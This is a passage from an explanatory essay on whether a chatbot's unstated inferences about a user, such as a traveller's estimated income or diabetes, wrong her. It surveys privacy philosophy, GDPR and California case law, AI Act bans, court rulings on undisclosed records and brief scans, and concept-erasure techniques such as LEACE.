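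A collective concern may not give Dana a complaint of her own. Suppose that for each user there is a one in 100,000 chance that somebody will extract an estimate of their income and misuse it. That is hardly a substantial risk to Dana. But if the service has 10 million users, we should expect about 100 victims, which is a good reason to regulate the company.

Mainz disputes the idea that using other people's data makes an inference a violation. In his example, a person has no Facebook account and hides her politics, but Facebook infers her views from those of her friends. He says that people constantly make the same sort of inference about each other, and that nobody thinks this violates rights. If Facebook wrongs her, he thinks it does so through how it uses the inference or how it obtained her friends' contact lists.

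The people who supplied the data might also seem to share the blame. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz imagine that Peter takes a genetic test and posts online that he is predisposed to heart disease. His post reveals the same about his identical twin, Carl, who had kept it secret for years. Munch and Mainz leave open whether Peter wrongs Carl, but argue that a verdict that he does would not extend to most cases in which sharing something about oneself reveals something about others.

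One of their premises is that people's duties should depend only on facts they could in principle find out. Someone who complained online about shift work ten years ago could hardly have known that the post would help a model guess Dana's income. But the company can test what its model infers, so it doesn't have that excuse.

### Income and illness

Dana's best argument about her income rests on Rumbold and Wilson's view. She didn't mean to disclose it, and many people prefer to keep their pay private, so anyone who tried to work it out from her remark would infringe her right, if only slightly. The model might be excused on the same grounds as the guest who can't help noticing that his friend isn't a chef. The company can't use that excuse so easily, because it chose to run the model. But it ran the model to offer a chatbot, and it made no particular effort to find out what Dana earns. Mainz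 would add that she mentioned the shifts freely.

Suppose Dana also asks for an aisle seat, explaining that she has been very thirsty lately and gets up several times a night. These are common symptoms of diabetes. The model's activations encode an estimate that she has it, but the reply mentions only the seat.

If Dana knows she has diabetes and is hiding it from her employer, her complaint is stronger than the one about her income. People generally want to keep their medical histories private, so the company had reason to expect her to mind. She could also lose a job if the estimate leaked. Mainz would still compare her to Smith, who revealed his kidney failure by mentioning dialysis. On an access account, she has lost no privacy so long as no one learns of the estimate, unless the chatbot itself counts as someone who can learn it.

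If Dana doesn't know that she has diabetes, she hasn't been keeping it secret, and she might well want to be told. A doctor who noticed the symptoms and said nothing would be failing her. Rumbold and Wilson allow a person's own interests to justify infringing her privacy, and Dana's health would be an excellent justification. But the inference can help her only if the chatbot tells her about it. If the chatbot stays silent, it keeps her condition private but withholds the one benefit that could have justified the inference.

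## Does data protection law cover what a model infers but does not say?

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine alone can invade someone's privacy, but the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) can apply to automated processing of personal data even if no person ever looks at the data. The GDPR covers Dana's remark about swapping shifts if the chatbot company can connect the remark with her. It is less clear whether it covers the estimate of her income, which the model calculates in passing and nobody records.

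### Personal data, processing and profiling

Article 4 of the GDPR defines *personal data* as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". If Dana has an account, the company can identify her, and an estimate of her income clearly relates to her. It is less clear whether the model's activations count as "information". The definition doesn't require data to be readable without special tools, so it doesn't matter that activations are lists of numbers. But a regulator would have to show that those numbers contain an estimate of Dana's income, and a successful probe is weak evidence of that.

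*Processing* means any operation on personal data, such as collecting, storing, using or erasing it, and the definition sets no minimum duration. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board, through which national regulators issue joint guidance, describes a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have consented, but the Board says the hotel also needs consent from every other guest whose face the system scans. By the same reasoning, running a model on Dana's message is processing, however briefly the activations last. Some of them may outlast the reply, because companies often store part of the calculation for minutes or hours in case the user writes again.

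*Profiling* means using personal data automatically "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, including their economic situation and health. An estimate of Dana's income is the kind of result this definition describes. But "to evaluate" suggests that evaluation has to be the purpose, and the company runs the model to answer a question about flights. Dana's lawyer could reply that people need protection from being evaluated whatever the purpose, and the text doesn't settle whether purpose matters.

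Most duties in the GDPR apply to all processing, whether or not this label fits. Article 6 requires the company to have a legal basis, such as a contract with Dana or a legitimate interest that her own interests don't override. Article 5 allows it to use only the data it needs for its purpose. Dana could argue that the company doesn't need to know her income to list flights. The company could answer that it uses only her message, which it does need, and that the income estimate is a side effect.

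The GDPR does not apply to what people do in "a purely personal or household activity". So if Dana runs an open model on her own laptop, the GDPR gives her no rights over what the model infers, even though the activations may be exactly the same as when a company runs it.

### Opinions in a file

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled several times on whether an assessment of a person is that person's data. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see officials' internal notes on their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in these notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the analysis was information about how the authority had applied the law, and that applicants could not check its accuracy as they could check a date of birth.

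Dana would have no right to see a model's estimate if it were like that legal analysis, but *Nowak* (2017) makes this unlikely. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because opinions and assessments count if they are linked to a person by their content, purpose *or* effect. Any one of these links is enough, so an estimate that Dana is uneducated is about her because of its content, even if it has no effect on anything.

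But both cases concerned documents that someone had written and filed, so neither settles whether data protection law covers an assessment that exists only as a step in a calculation.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court came closer to regulating an inference itself. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision, of the kind Article 22 restricts, when it calculates a person's score and a lender relies heavily on that score in deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 therefore applies to the agency even though the lender makes the final choice. But the ruling depends on someone using the score, and nobody uses the estimate of Dana's income.

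### Traits that data reveal indirectly

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's health or sexual orientation, or data that reveal such things as ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It does not list income or education. An estimate that Dana has diabetes could therefore have much stronger protection than an estimate that she is poor.

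The Court has interpreted this list broadly. *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. A state commission published parts of the declarations online, and the Court held that Article 9 applied because someone's sexual orientation could be deduced from their partner's name. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), which concerned Facebook's records of the other websites its users visited, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for medicines sold only by pharmacies were health data, even when no prescription was needed and the medicine was only probably for the customer.

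After these rulings, the company could not defend the diabetes estimate by saying that it might be wrong or that nobody had wanted it. The rulings also suggest that Dana's remark about being thirsty at night was health data before the model had estimated anything, since a reader could deduce her condition from the remark. The company would then need her explicit consent, or another exception, to process the message. People often mention symptoms, partners and opinions to chatbots, so this reading would put a large share of conversations under the strictest rules. A court might try to avoid that result by distinguishing a pharmacy order, which plainly concerns someone's health, from a request for an aisle seat.

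### A right to reasonable inferences

Even when an inference is personal data, the person it describes may be able to do little about it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) call inferences "economy class" personal data. They argue that people have weaker rights to see, correct, delete or object to inferences than to other personal data, often because companies can invoke trade secrets and similar interests. They blame the Court's view that data protection law mainly governs the data that goes into an evaluation. Someone who disputes the evaluation itself has to rely on other laws, such as those on immigration or exams.

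They propose that before a company draws a high-risk inference, it should have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the company's purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. An inference would be high-risk if it invaded someone's privacy or damaged their reputation. It would also be high-risk if someone used it for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects and it was hard to verify because it was a prediction or an opinion.

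The diabetes estimate would probably count as invading Dana's privacy, and the income estimate might. The estimate that she is uneducated could damage her reputation only if somebody learned of it. The company would struggle to justify these estimates, since a traveller's income and schooling are irrelevant to a list of flights, and models guessed most traits of real users badly. The proposal suits a shop that buys software to score its customers' wealth, because the shop has chosen that inference and can describe it beforehand. A chatbot company cannot list everything its model might estimate about a user, but it could test for common traits such as income and publish the results.

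Some of the gaps in data protection law that Wachter and Mittelstadt described have narrowed. They discussed whether an inference about a sensitive trait has to be intentional or reliable before Article 9 applies, and the EU Court of Justice later rejected both conditions in *Meta Platforms*. But the EU has not adopted their proposed right to reasonable inferences, which they say lawmakers would have to balance against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

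### Correcting a guess

In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) checked whether each right in the GDPR applies to *inferred data*, meaning information that a company has derived from other data instead of obtaining it from the person or a third party. The table gives their answers and applies them to a company's stored estimate of Dana's income.

| Right | Does it apply to inferred data? | What it would mean for Dana |
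|---|---|---|
| Information (Articles 12–14) | Unclear | The company might have to tell her that it makes such estimates |
| Access (Article 15) | Partly | She might be able to see the estimate |
| Rectification (Article 16) | No | She could not have it corrected |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | She could have it deleted on certain grounds |
| Restriction (Article 18) | Yes, after an objection | The company would stop using it while it considered her objection |
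| Portability (Article 20) | Probably not | She could not transfer it to another service |
| Objection and automated decisions (Articles 21–22) | Yes | She could object to the company making or using it |

Whether the right to rectification covers inferences is disputed. In 2018 guidelines on profiling, the EU's regulators said that people can correct both the data behind a profile and the profile itself. But correcting the profile may achieve little, as their own example shows. A doctor's computer places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease, and the patient never develops it. The regulators say that the profile was not necessarily inaccurate, because it classed the patient only as more likely to develop the disease. The patient may still add a statement to the record.

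*Nowak* raises the same problem. The Court said that an exam candidate cannot use the right to rectification to replace wrong answers with correct ones. An examiner's comments would be inaccurate if, for example, they failed to record what the examiner thought. Similarly, if the model gives a 70% probability that Dana, a surgeon, has a low income, the estimate is misleading about her but still accurately records the model's assessment.

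Dana could add a statement of her own by telling the chatbot that she is a surgeon. But she would have to reveal something private to correct a guess about it, and the model might not revise its estimate. If the company has not stored the estimate, there is also no lasting record to correct.

### Data in the weights and guesses in a conversation

Most of what regulators have published about language models concerns whether a model's weights contain personal data from its training text, rather than what the model infers about a user. In 2024 the privacy campaign group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. That error came from what the model had learned, or failed to learn, in training. The estimate about Dana comes from her own message, and she need not appear in the training text.

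Custers and Vrabec use the example of a statistic that 55% of teenagers are gamers. The statistic is not personal data, because it identifies nobody. It becomes personal data when someone applies it to John, a teenager, and concludes that there is a 55% chance he is a gamer. Similarly, a model's weights may contain a general association between shift work and low pay, which is nobody's personal data. If the model applies that association to Dana, the result is about her.

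Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data, so people have no rights over the model itself, but that they do have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. This leaves out the activations that the model computes between input and output.

The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view of model weights in its Opinion 28/2024. It said regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain it through ordinary questions. The Board excluded profiling and sensitive data, so the opinion doesn't settle Dana's case either.

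The opinion is still relevant if the company relies on its legitimate interests. Regulators must then consider what users can reasonably expect, and the Board says that telling users about processing is not enough by itself to make it something they could expect. A mention of "personalisation" in a privacy policy would therefore do little to show that Dana should have expected the model to estimate her income.

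### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One aim was to clarify when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are personal data. According to the IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, the Commission was responding to a September ruling by the Court, which confirmed that such data can be personal data in some circumstances.

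The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the Council's definition as "relative", meaning that the same data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the person but not for one that cannot. The two accounts may differ because a new article on pseudonymisation accompanies the old definition. The difference matters little for Dana, because a company that has her account can identify her on either reading.

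The Council also wants to make it easier to use personal data for AI. noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that companies could assume a legitimate interest whenever they process data "in the context of AI", without asking for consent. The Council's text keeps people's right to object. If it became law, Dana would find it harder to argue that the company had no legal basis for running its model on her message. None of this is in force yet. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027. Only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council.

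### California

California's privacy statute (Civil Code section 1798.140) defines personal information to include inferences drawn from other personal information "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects characteristics such as preferences, behaviour, intelligence or abilities. An estimate that Dana is uneducated fits that list well. The difficulty is again the purpose, since the company did not set out to create a profile of her.

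In Opinion No. 20-303, issued in 2022, the state's Attorney General concluded that consumers may see inferences that a business has generated internally, even if it drew them entirely from public records, unless a statutory exception applies. A business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, but it must show that any inference it withholds on that ground is one. The opinion excludes inferences made for purposes other than building a profile, such as working out a customer's full ZIP code to deliver a package. The company could argue that its estimate of Dana's income is, like the ZIP code, a by-product of serving her. The opinion also refers to inferences that a business *holds*. Courts may consider the opinion's reasoning but don't have to follow it.

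A 2024 amendment, Assembly Bill 1008, added that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This most obviously covers a model that has memorised somebody's address. Dana could argue that it also covers a chatbot that would state her income if asked. The wording would not cover an estimate that could never affect any output, though the statute's list of formats is explicitly incomplete.

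California gives consumers a separate right to limit how businesses use sensitive information, including information about their health. Under section 1798.121, that right applies only if a business processes the information to infer characteristics about the consumer. The company could therefore argue that the right does not apply because it read Dana's remark about thirst only to find her a seat. In *Meta Platforms*, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's purpose does not affect whether data are sensitive.

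### Bans on inferring

The EU's AI Act (2024) goes further than data protection law by banning some inferences outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with exceptions that include some police work. An employer who installed software to detect boredom in call-centre workers' voices would break the law even if nobody acted on the results.

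Of existing rules, these come closest to treating an inference as wrong in itself, but lawmakers banned emotion inference to prevent the harm that might follow from it. The Act's preamble cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which could lead to people being treated badly, and doubts about whether such systems are reliable.

Neither ban protects Dana. She typed her message, and under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, inferring emotions from the content of written text falls outside the emotion ban because the text is not biometric data. Analysing *how* someone types, such as the rhythm of the keystrokes, can fall within it. The biometric ban does not list income, education or health among its traits. Even if Dana had spoken to the chatbot and its activations had encoded her ethnicity, that ban would still not apply, because the Act defines a biometric categorisation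 system by its purpose, and the company built its system to hold conversations.

The EU amended the AI Act in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes kept the Act's main provisions and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of people.

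### What Dana could demand today

If Dana lives in the EU, she can ask the company for a copy of her personal data. The company must normally respond within a month, free of charge, under Articles 12 and 15 of the GDPR. The copy should include her conversations, any notes the chatbot has saved about her and any scores the company has attached to her account, because the right of access covers inferred data, according to the Board's 2023 guidelines on access. She can ask the company to delete a saved note that calls her poor. If the company relies on legitimate interests to process her data, she can object, and she can complain to a regulator if it refuses. If she used the chatbot without an account, the company may be unable to tell which conversation was hers, and Article 11 then suspends most of these rights unless she supplies details that identify her.

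In California, she could ask a business covered by the statute to disclose the inferences it holds about her and to correct any that are inaccurate. She could also ask it to delete her messages, but the right to deletion in section 1798.105 covers only information the business collected *from* her, which arguably excludes its own inferences.

She probably could not demand that the company read the activations. The Board's guidelines apply the right of access to the data a company has when the request arrives, and by then the activations from her conversation about Hawaii would usually be gone. The company could then truthfully reply that it holds no estimate of her income. It could run the conversation through the model again and train a probe to estimate her income, but that would create a new record about her.

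## Have courts treated an undisclosed record or inference as an injury?

Even if Dana showed that the chatbot company had broken data protection law, a court might ask how this injured her. Courts have faced similar questions about false labels in files that nobody requested, a political leaning that an algorithm calculated but nobody passed on, and scans that police computers deleted within seconds. Their answers differ, partly because some courts were deciding who may sue or receive money, and others when a government must justify its actions.

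### Terrorist alerts in a credit file

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three main American credit agencies. The report included a warning that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her name. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, which thousands of law-abiding Americans share with someone on the list.

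Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million in total, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. But during the seven months the case covered, TransUnion had sent reports to potential creditors about only 1,853 of them. The alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in its files. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that these 6,332 people could not sue for damages in federal court, even assuming that TransUnion had broken the law.

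The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, which the majority took to require a "concrete" harm. A concrete harm can be physical or financial, or it can closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. The nearest traditional harm here was defamation, which requires communicating the statement to a third party. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the unsent alerts to a defamatory letter kept in its writer's desk drawer. He wrote that such a letter harms nobody, "no matter how insulting the letter is".

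The plaintiffs replied that TransUnion's employees and printing contractors had handled the information. Kavanaugh said they had raised the argument too late, and that it would generally require evidence that someone had "actually read and not merely processed" the document. That requirement would work against Dana, because a computer processes the chatbot's activations and nobody reads them.

But the comparison to a letter in a drawer concerns harm to reputation. Kavanaugh quotes a legal historian who says defamation claims were based on "the loss of credit or fame, and not the insult". An unread letter can't damage anyone's reputation, but the person it describes might still object to what the writer thinks. The Court did not address whether that objection is justified.

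The plaintiffs also argued that TransUnion could have sent out the alerts at any time. Kavanaugh answered that a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver has no claim for damages if she arrives safely. People who face a serious and imminent risk can ask a court to prevent the harm, but the 6,332 class members had not proved that they faced one. They also had not shown that they knew about the alerts, so many would have learned of their "injury" only when they received a cheque compensating them for it. Kavanaugh left open whether distress at discovering such a risk could be a concrete harm.

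Justice Thomas, in a dissent that three other justices joined, argued that courts had for centuries let people sue over a violation of their private rights without showing a loss. A landowner, for example, could sue a trespasser who had damaged nothing. Congress had required TransUnion to take reasonable care over the accuracy of each person's report, so TransUnion owed that duty to each person individually. Thomas thought a breach of that duty was enough for that person to sue. He noted that "injury" comes from Latin words for "not" and "right". His argument depends on the distinction between harming people and wronging them, and his trespasser resembles the stranger who naps in someone's bed and leaves everything clean.

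Justice Kagan did not think every breach was enough, but she thought judges should usually defer to Congress about what counts as a real harm. She also asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. TransUnion had sent out reports on nearly a quarter of the group in just seven months.

Thomas's reasoning would help Dana only if a statute gave her a right against the company over its model's estimates. He also pointed out that state courts do not have to follow the federal limits on who may sue. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court had already let a mother sue an amusement park for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint without the written consent that state law required. She did not have to show any further harm.

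### A party affinity that stayed in the file

Österreichische Post, Austria's postal service, began collecting information about the population's political leanings in 2017. It used an algorithm to estimate from social and demographic statistics which parties people were likely to favour, so that it could sell the results for election advertising. According to noyb's *No non-material damages for GDPR violations (C-300/21)?*, an Austrian lawyer asked for his data and learned that the Post had inferred he had a high affinity for the right-wing Freedom Party. The law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2023) reports that he felt insulted. He sued for €1,000, although the Post had not shared the inference with anyone.

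According to the law firm CMS, the Austrian Supreme Court held that the label was sensitive data because it attributed a political opinion to him, and that the Post had acted unlawfully by calculating it without his explicit consent. The lower courts had ordered the Post to stop but refused him compensation, according to RPC's *CJEU rules on right to compensation under Article 82 EU GDPR*. A person can therefore have a legal right to stop an inference without a right to compensation for it.

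The Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) when the GDPR entitles people to compensation. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023), gives three conditions: a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. A breach alone is not enough, but the damage can be emotional and does not have to reach any particular level of seriousness. The CJEU did not decide whether the great upset, loss of confidence and feeling of exposure the man had claimed entitled him to compensation. According to a commentary in EU Law Live, it could have said much more clearly what counts as non-material damage.

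This case is closer to Dana's than *TransUnion* is, because the Post inferred the label from statistics. The man's distress could count even though no outsider had seen the label, but he felt it only because he had asked for his data and found out. The woman in Chen and colleagues' study who was a little offended by the model's estimates of her could also describe a reaction, but Dana doesn't know that the estimate exists and so has no reaction to describe.

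### Fear, annoyance and apologies

In December 2023, in a case against Bulgaria's tax agency, the CJEU held that fear of misuse after a breach can be damage on its own, as Agence Europe's *According to EU Court of Justice, fear of potential misuse* reports. But in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), it ruled out compensation for a purely hypothetical risk. Staff at a German electronics shop had given a customer's appliance and contract papers to another customer. The papers listed the first customer's employer, income and bank details. The staff got them back within half an hour, apparently before anyone had read them. The Court held that if the other customer had not learned what was in the papers, the first customer's fear of future misuse did not entitle them to compensation.

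Later in 2024, in a case about Bulgaria's commercial register, the Court accepted that losing control of personal data for a limited time can be damage if the person shows they actually suffered it. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone else. The Court held that feelings such as fear or annoyance can be damage if the applicant proves both the feelings and their negative consequences. In 2021, Austria's Supreme Court had already upheld an award of €500 to a man who was "massively annoyed" at having no control over his data for a long time (Janisch 2023).

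British courts have been stricter. The media law blog Inforrm (2023) compares the CJEU's reasoning in the Austrian case with *Lloyd v Google* (2021). In *Lloyd*, the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked without consent. The court held that, under the data protection statute then in force, the users could not recover money solely for losing control of their data.

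In another 2024 case, the CJEU held that an apology can be sufficient compensation if it fully makes up for the damage. A Latvian consumer agency had made a video that imitated a well-known motoring journalist without his consent. Basu and Schroeder treat a duty to apologise as a sign that a belief has wronged someone, but under the GDPR a court can treat an apology as compensation only after the person has proved some damage.

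### Fingerprints and DNA in a police database

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a government has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), police had arrested one applicant, S., at age 11 for attempted robbery and the other, Michael Marper, for harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper, but the police kept both applicants' fingerprints, DNA samples and DNA profiles with no time limit.

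The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. Following earlier rulings, they said that storing data about someone's private life interferes with this right, even if no one later uses the data. An interference is lawful if the government can justify it, but the judges thought that keeping unconvicted people's data indefinitely went too far.

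The British government argued that a DNA profile was only a sequence of numbers. The judges replied that it was still personal, even though only a computer could make sense of it and only a few people could interpret the result. They added that officials could use the profiles to infer people's ethnic origin, which made keeping them more sensitive. The argument that a language model's activations are only numbers would probably fail too.

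The judges were also concerned about stigma, because the police were treating unconvicted people like convicted criminals. This concern resembles Dana's objection to being ranked. However, the judges awarded the applicants no money for their distress because they considered the finding of a violation sufficient redress.

### Scans that vanish

Unlike the police records in *S. and Marper*, the chatbot's activations soon disappear. German judges have considered data that disappeared even sooner. Police in several German states use roadside cameras that read the number plate of every passing car and compare it with lists of wanted vehicles. If there is no match, the system deletes the number immediately.

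In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down two states' laws on automatic license-plate checks. But it said that a check did not interfere with a driver's rights if the system found no match and deleted the plate at once, without a trace and without identifying anyone. In December 2018, ruling on a driver's complaint about Bavaria's system, the court abandoned that view and held that the system interferes with the rights of everyone whose plate it checks, even when it finds no match.

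The judges reasoned that the police check innocent drivers deliberately, because they can find wanted cars only by checking all of them. Each driver may continue freely only if the police have nothing against them, and the judges regarded this condition as a restriction of freedom whatever its consequences. They said people in a free society should generally be able to travel without the state recording them at will or making them answer for their honesty. They did not ban the checks, but they required stricter limits on when police may use them.

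One exception matters for Dana. A system does not interfere with people's rights if it captures their data unintentionally, for purely technical reasons, and immediately discards it anonymously, without a trace and without the authorities having any interest in it. A camera that accidentally filmed pedestrians might qualify, but the number-plate system does not, because its purpose is to check each plate.

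British judges reached a similar result about live face recognition. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police for using it in Cardiff on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The software measured the faces of passers-by, compared them with a watch list and deleted the measurements almost instantly if there was no match. In 2019 the High Court considered the police's use lawful, but held that the software interfered with Bridges's private life even if it processed his face only for a moment and no human saw the measurements.

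In 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed that the police had acted lawfully, mainly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. It also found that the police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But it called the effect on Bridges negligible, and said that such an effect does not become weightier because many other people are affected in the same way. If a court took that approach to Dana, her complaint would remain slight even if millions of users could make the same one.

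### What decides each case

| Case | What happened to the information | What the judges treated as decisive |
|---|---|---|
| *TransUnion* (2021) | Stayed in the company's files | Whether the company had sent it to a third party |
| *Österreichische Post* (2023) | Stayed in the company's files | Whether the breach had caused damage, which could be emotional |
| *S. and Marper* (2008) | Police kept it indefinitely | Storage by the state |
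| German number plates (2018) | Police system deleted it at once | The state's deliberate check |
| *Bridges* (2019–2020) | Police system deleted it almost at once | Processing of a face by the state, however brief |

The last three rulings address a different question from the first two. A government must give a good reason for interfering with someone's rights, whereas *TransUnion* and *Österreichische Post* concern what people must show before they can sue a company or receive compensation. A judge could therefore consistently hold that a momentary scan requires justification and that a person who never noticed it should get no compensation.

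The reasons for concern also differ. The police can stop, search and arrest people, and nobody can opt out of being policed, so even a brief check is an exercise of power. Dana chose to use the chatbot, and its estimate of her income does not determine whether she may continue her journey.

### A private company's model

Dana would have little chance of winning damages in an American federal court, because the company has not sent the estimate about her to anyone and, unlike TransUnion, has not kept it in a file. In the EU she would have to show that the company had breached the GDPR and that the breach had upset her. She could feel upset if she read about user models and realised what the chatbot had probably inferred, but she would then have to prove that it had made the estimate.

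*S. and Marper* supports a complaint about the company's chat log better than one about the activations, because the company may keep the log for years. The Convention binds governments, not companies, but it also requires governments to protect people from each other. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose private employer had read his messages. A user could similarly complain that her country's courts had failed to protect her from a company.

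Germany's constitutional rights also influence how its judges settle disputes between private parties. In a 2019 case about a news magazine's online archive, the Constitutional Court said that people need protection from others who use their data in opaque ways to assign them traits, types or profiles. This closely matches the worry about user models. But the Court was concerned with profiles that considerably affect people's development or their equal place in society, and an estimate that affects nothing would be hard to describe that way.

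If judges applied the number-plate reasoning to companies, much would depend on what the company wanted to know. An ordinary chatbot's estimate of Dana's income seems to fall under the exception for data captured for technical reasons, because the estimate arises while the model is answering her question and the company has no interest in it. But if the company ran a probe on every message to find poor customers, it would be checking everyone deliberately, as the Bavarian police did, and deleting each result a second later would not excuse it.

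None of these cases involved a language model, and there may be no ruling yet on an inference that a model never stated. The best-known related lawsuits concern what chatbots wrote about people. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, for example, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters could quote the false statement to the judge, whereas Dana would have to rely on an expert's reading of activations that no longer exist.

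## Can the inferences be removed, and what would be lost?

If Dana persuaded the company that its chatbot should not estimate her income, engineers could instruct the model to ignore income, but that might change only what it writes. They could also try *concept erasure*, which means editing the model's activations so that a given kind of probe can no longer detect a given trait in them.

### Subtracting a direction

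In the two-number example, Dana's activation of (3, 1) scored 2.6 along the low-income direction, (0.6, 0.8), which gave a probability of about 93%. The simplest kind of erasure, called linear projection, removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. Engineers multiply the direction by the score and subtract the result:

(3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

The new score is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, so the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.5. Unlike steering, which adds the same amount to every activation, projection subtracts whatever amount brings each user's score to 0, so the probe outputs 0.5 for everyone.

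The edit doesn't affect a later layer whose weights are at right angles to the probe's. But a layer that used only the first number would now get 1.44 instead of 3, even if it used that number for something unrelated to income.

Software that erases the estimate this way first has to calculate the 2.6, the estimate Dana objects to. Engineers can avoid that step by changing the model's weights so that no layer writes anything along the direction. They would still need labelled examples to find the direction, so a company that wanted to stop estimating incomes would first have to collect some people's incomes or invent some users.

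Projection stops one probe from working, but a newly trained probe might find another direction that works. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than giving everyone the same answer if and only if every group has the same average activation. The paper's method makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

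They tested the edit on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies. Afterward, linear probes on the model's activations could only guess a person's gender. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from the same activations fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between its success rates for men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, even though linear probes still could not detect gender.

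### How the trait can come back

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that after erasure, one number in the activations is 2 or −2 for low-income users and 1 or −1 for everyone else, with each sign equally common in both groups. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives everyone the same probability. A probe that squares the number gets 4 for low-income users and 1 for the others, which separates them perfectly. A language model's layers include nonlinear steps, so a later layer might do something similar.

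How much a nonlinear probe can recover varies in practice. In the hospital summaries studied in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, a linear probe identified a patient's recorded race 20.5% of the time after one form of linear removal, where chance was 20%. A nonlinear probe reached 21.2%, which is above chance but of little use.

Stronger methods train a network to remove nonlinear traces as well. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tracked how much useful information such a method loses as it removes more of the trait. The loss was smaller for more capable language models, whose activations keep different kinds of information further apart. But as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, no method can completely erase a trait while keeping other information that reveals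 it. Income is a difficult case because it correlates with people's jobs, neighbourhoods and holiday plans.

The model can also recompute the trait if engineers edit only the last token's activation at one layer, because the next layer can still use the activation for the earlier token "shifts". To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues erase the trait at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the next layer, calculate a new projection there, and repeat this through the last layer.

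Even then, a trait that is unreadable across all users may be readable among users who have something in common. Suppose one number records whether a user works shifts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that 80% of low-income users and 20% of other users do. The groups' averages are 0.8 and 0.2. An eraser could make them equal by deleting the number, but the chatbot would then lose the information about who works shifts. Or it could use other information in the activations to lower each low-income user's number by 0.6. Both groups would then average 0.2, but among shift workers, low-income users would have 0.4 and the others 1, so anyone who looked only at shift workers could tell the two groups apart.

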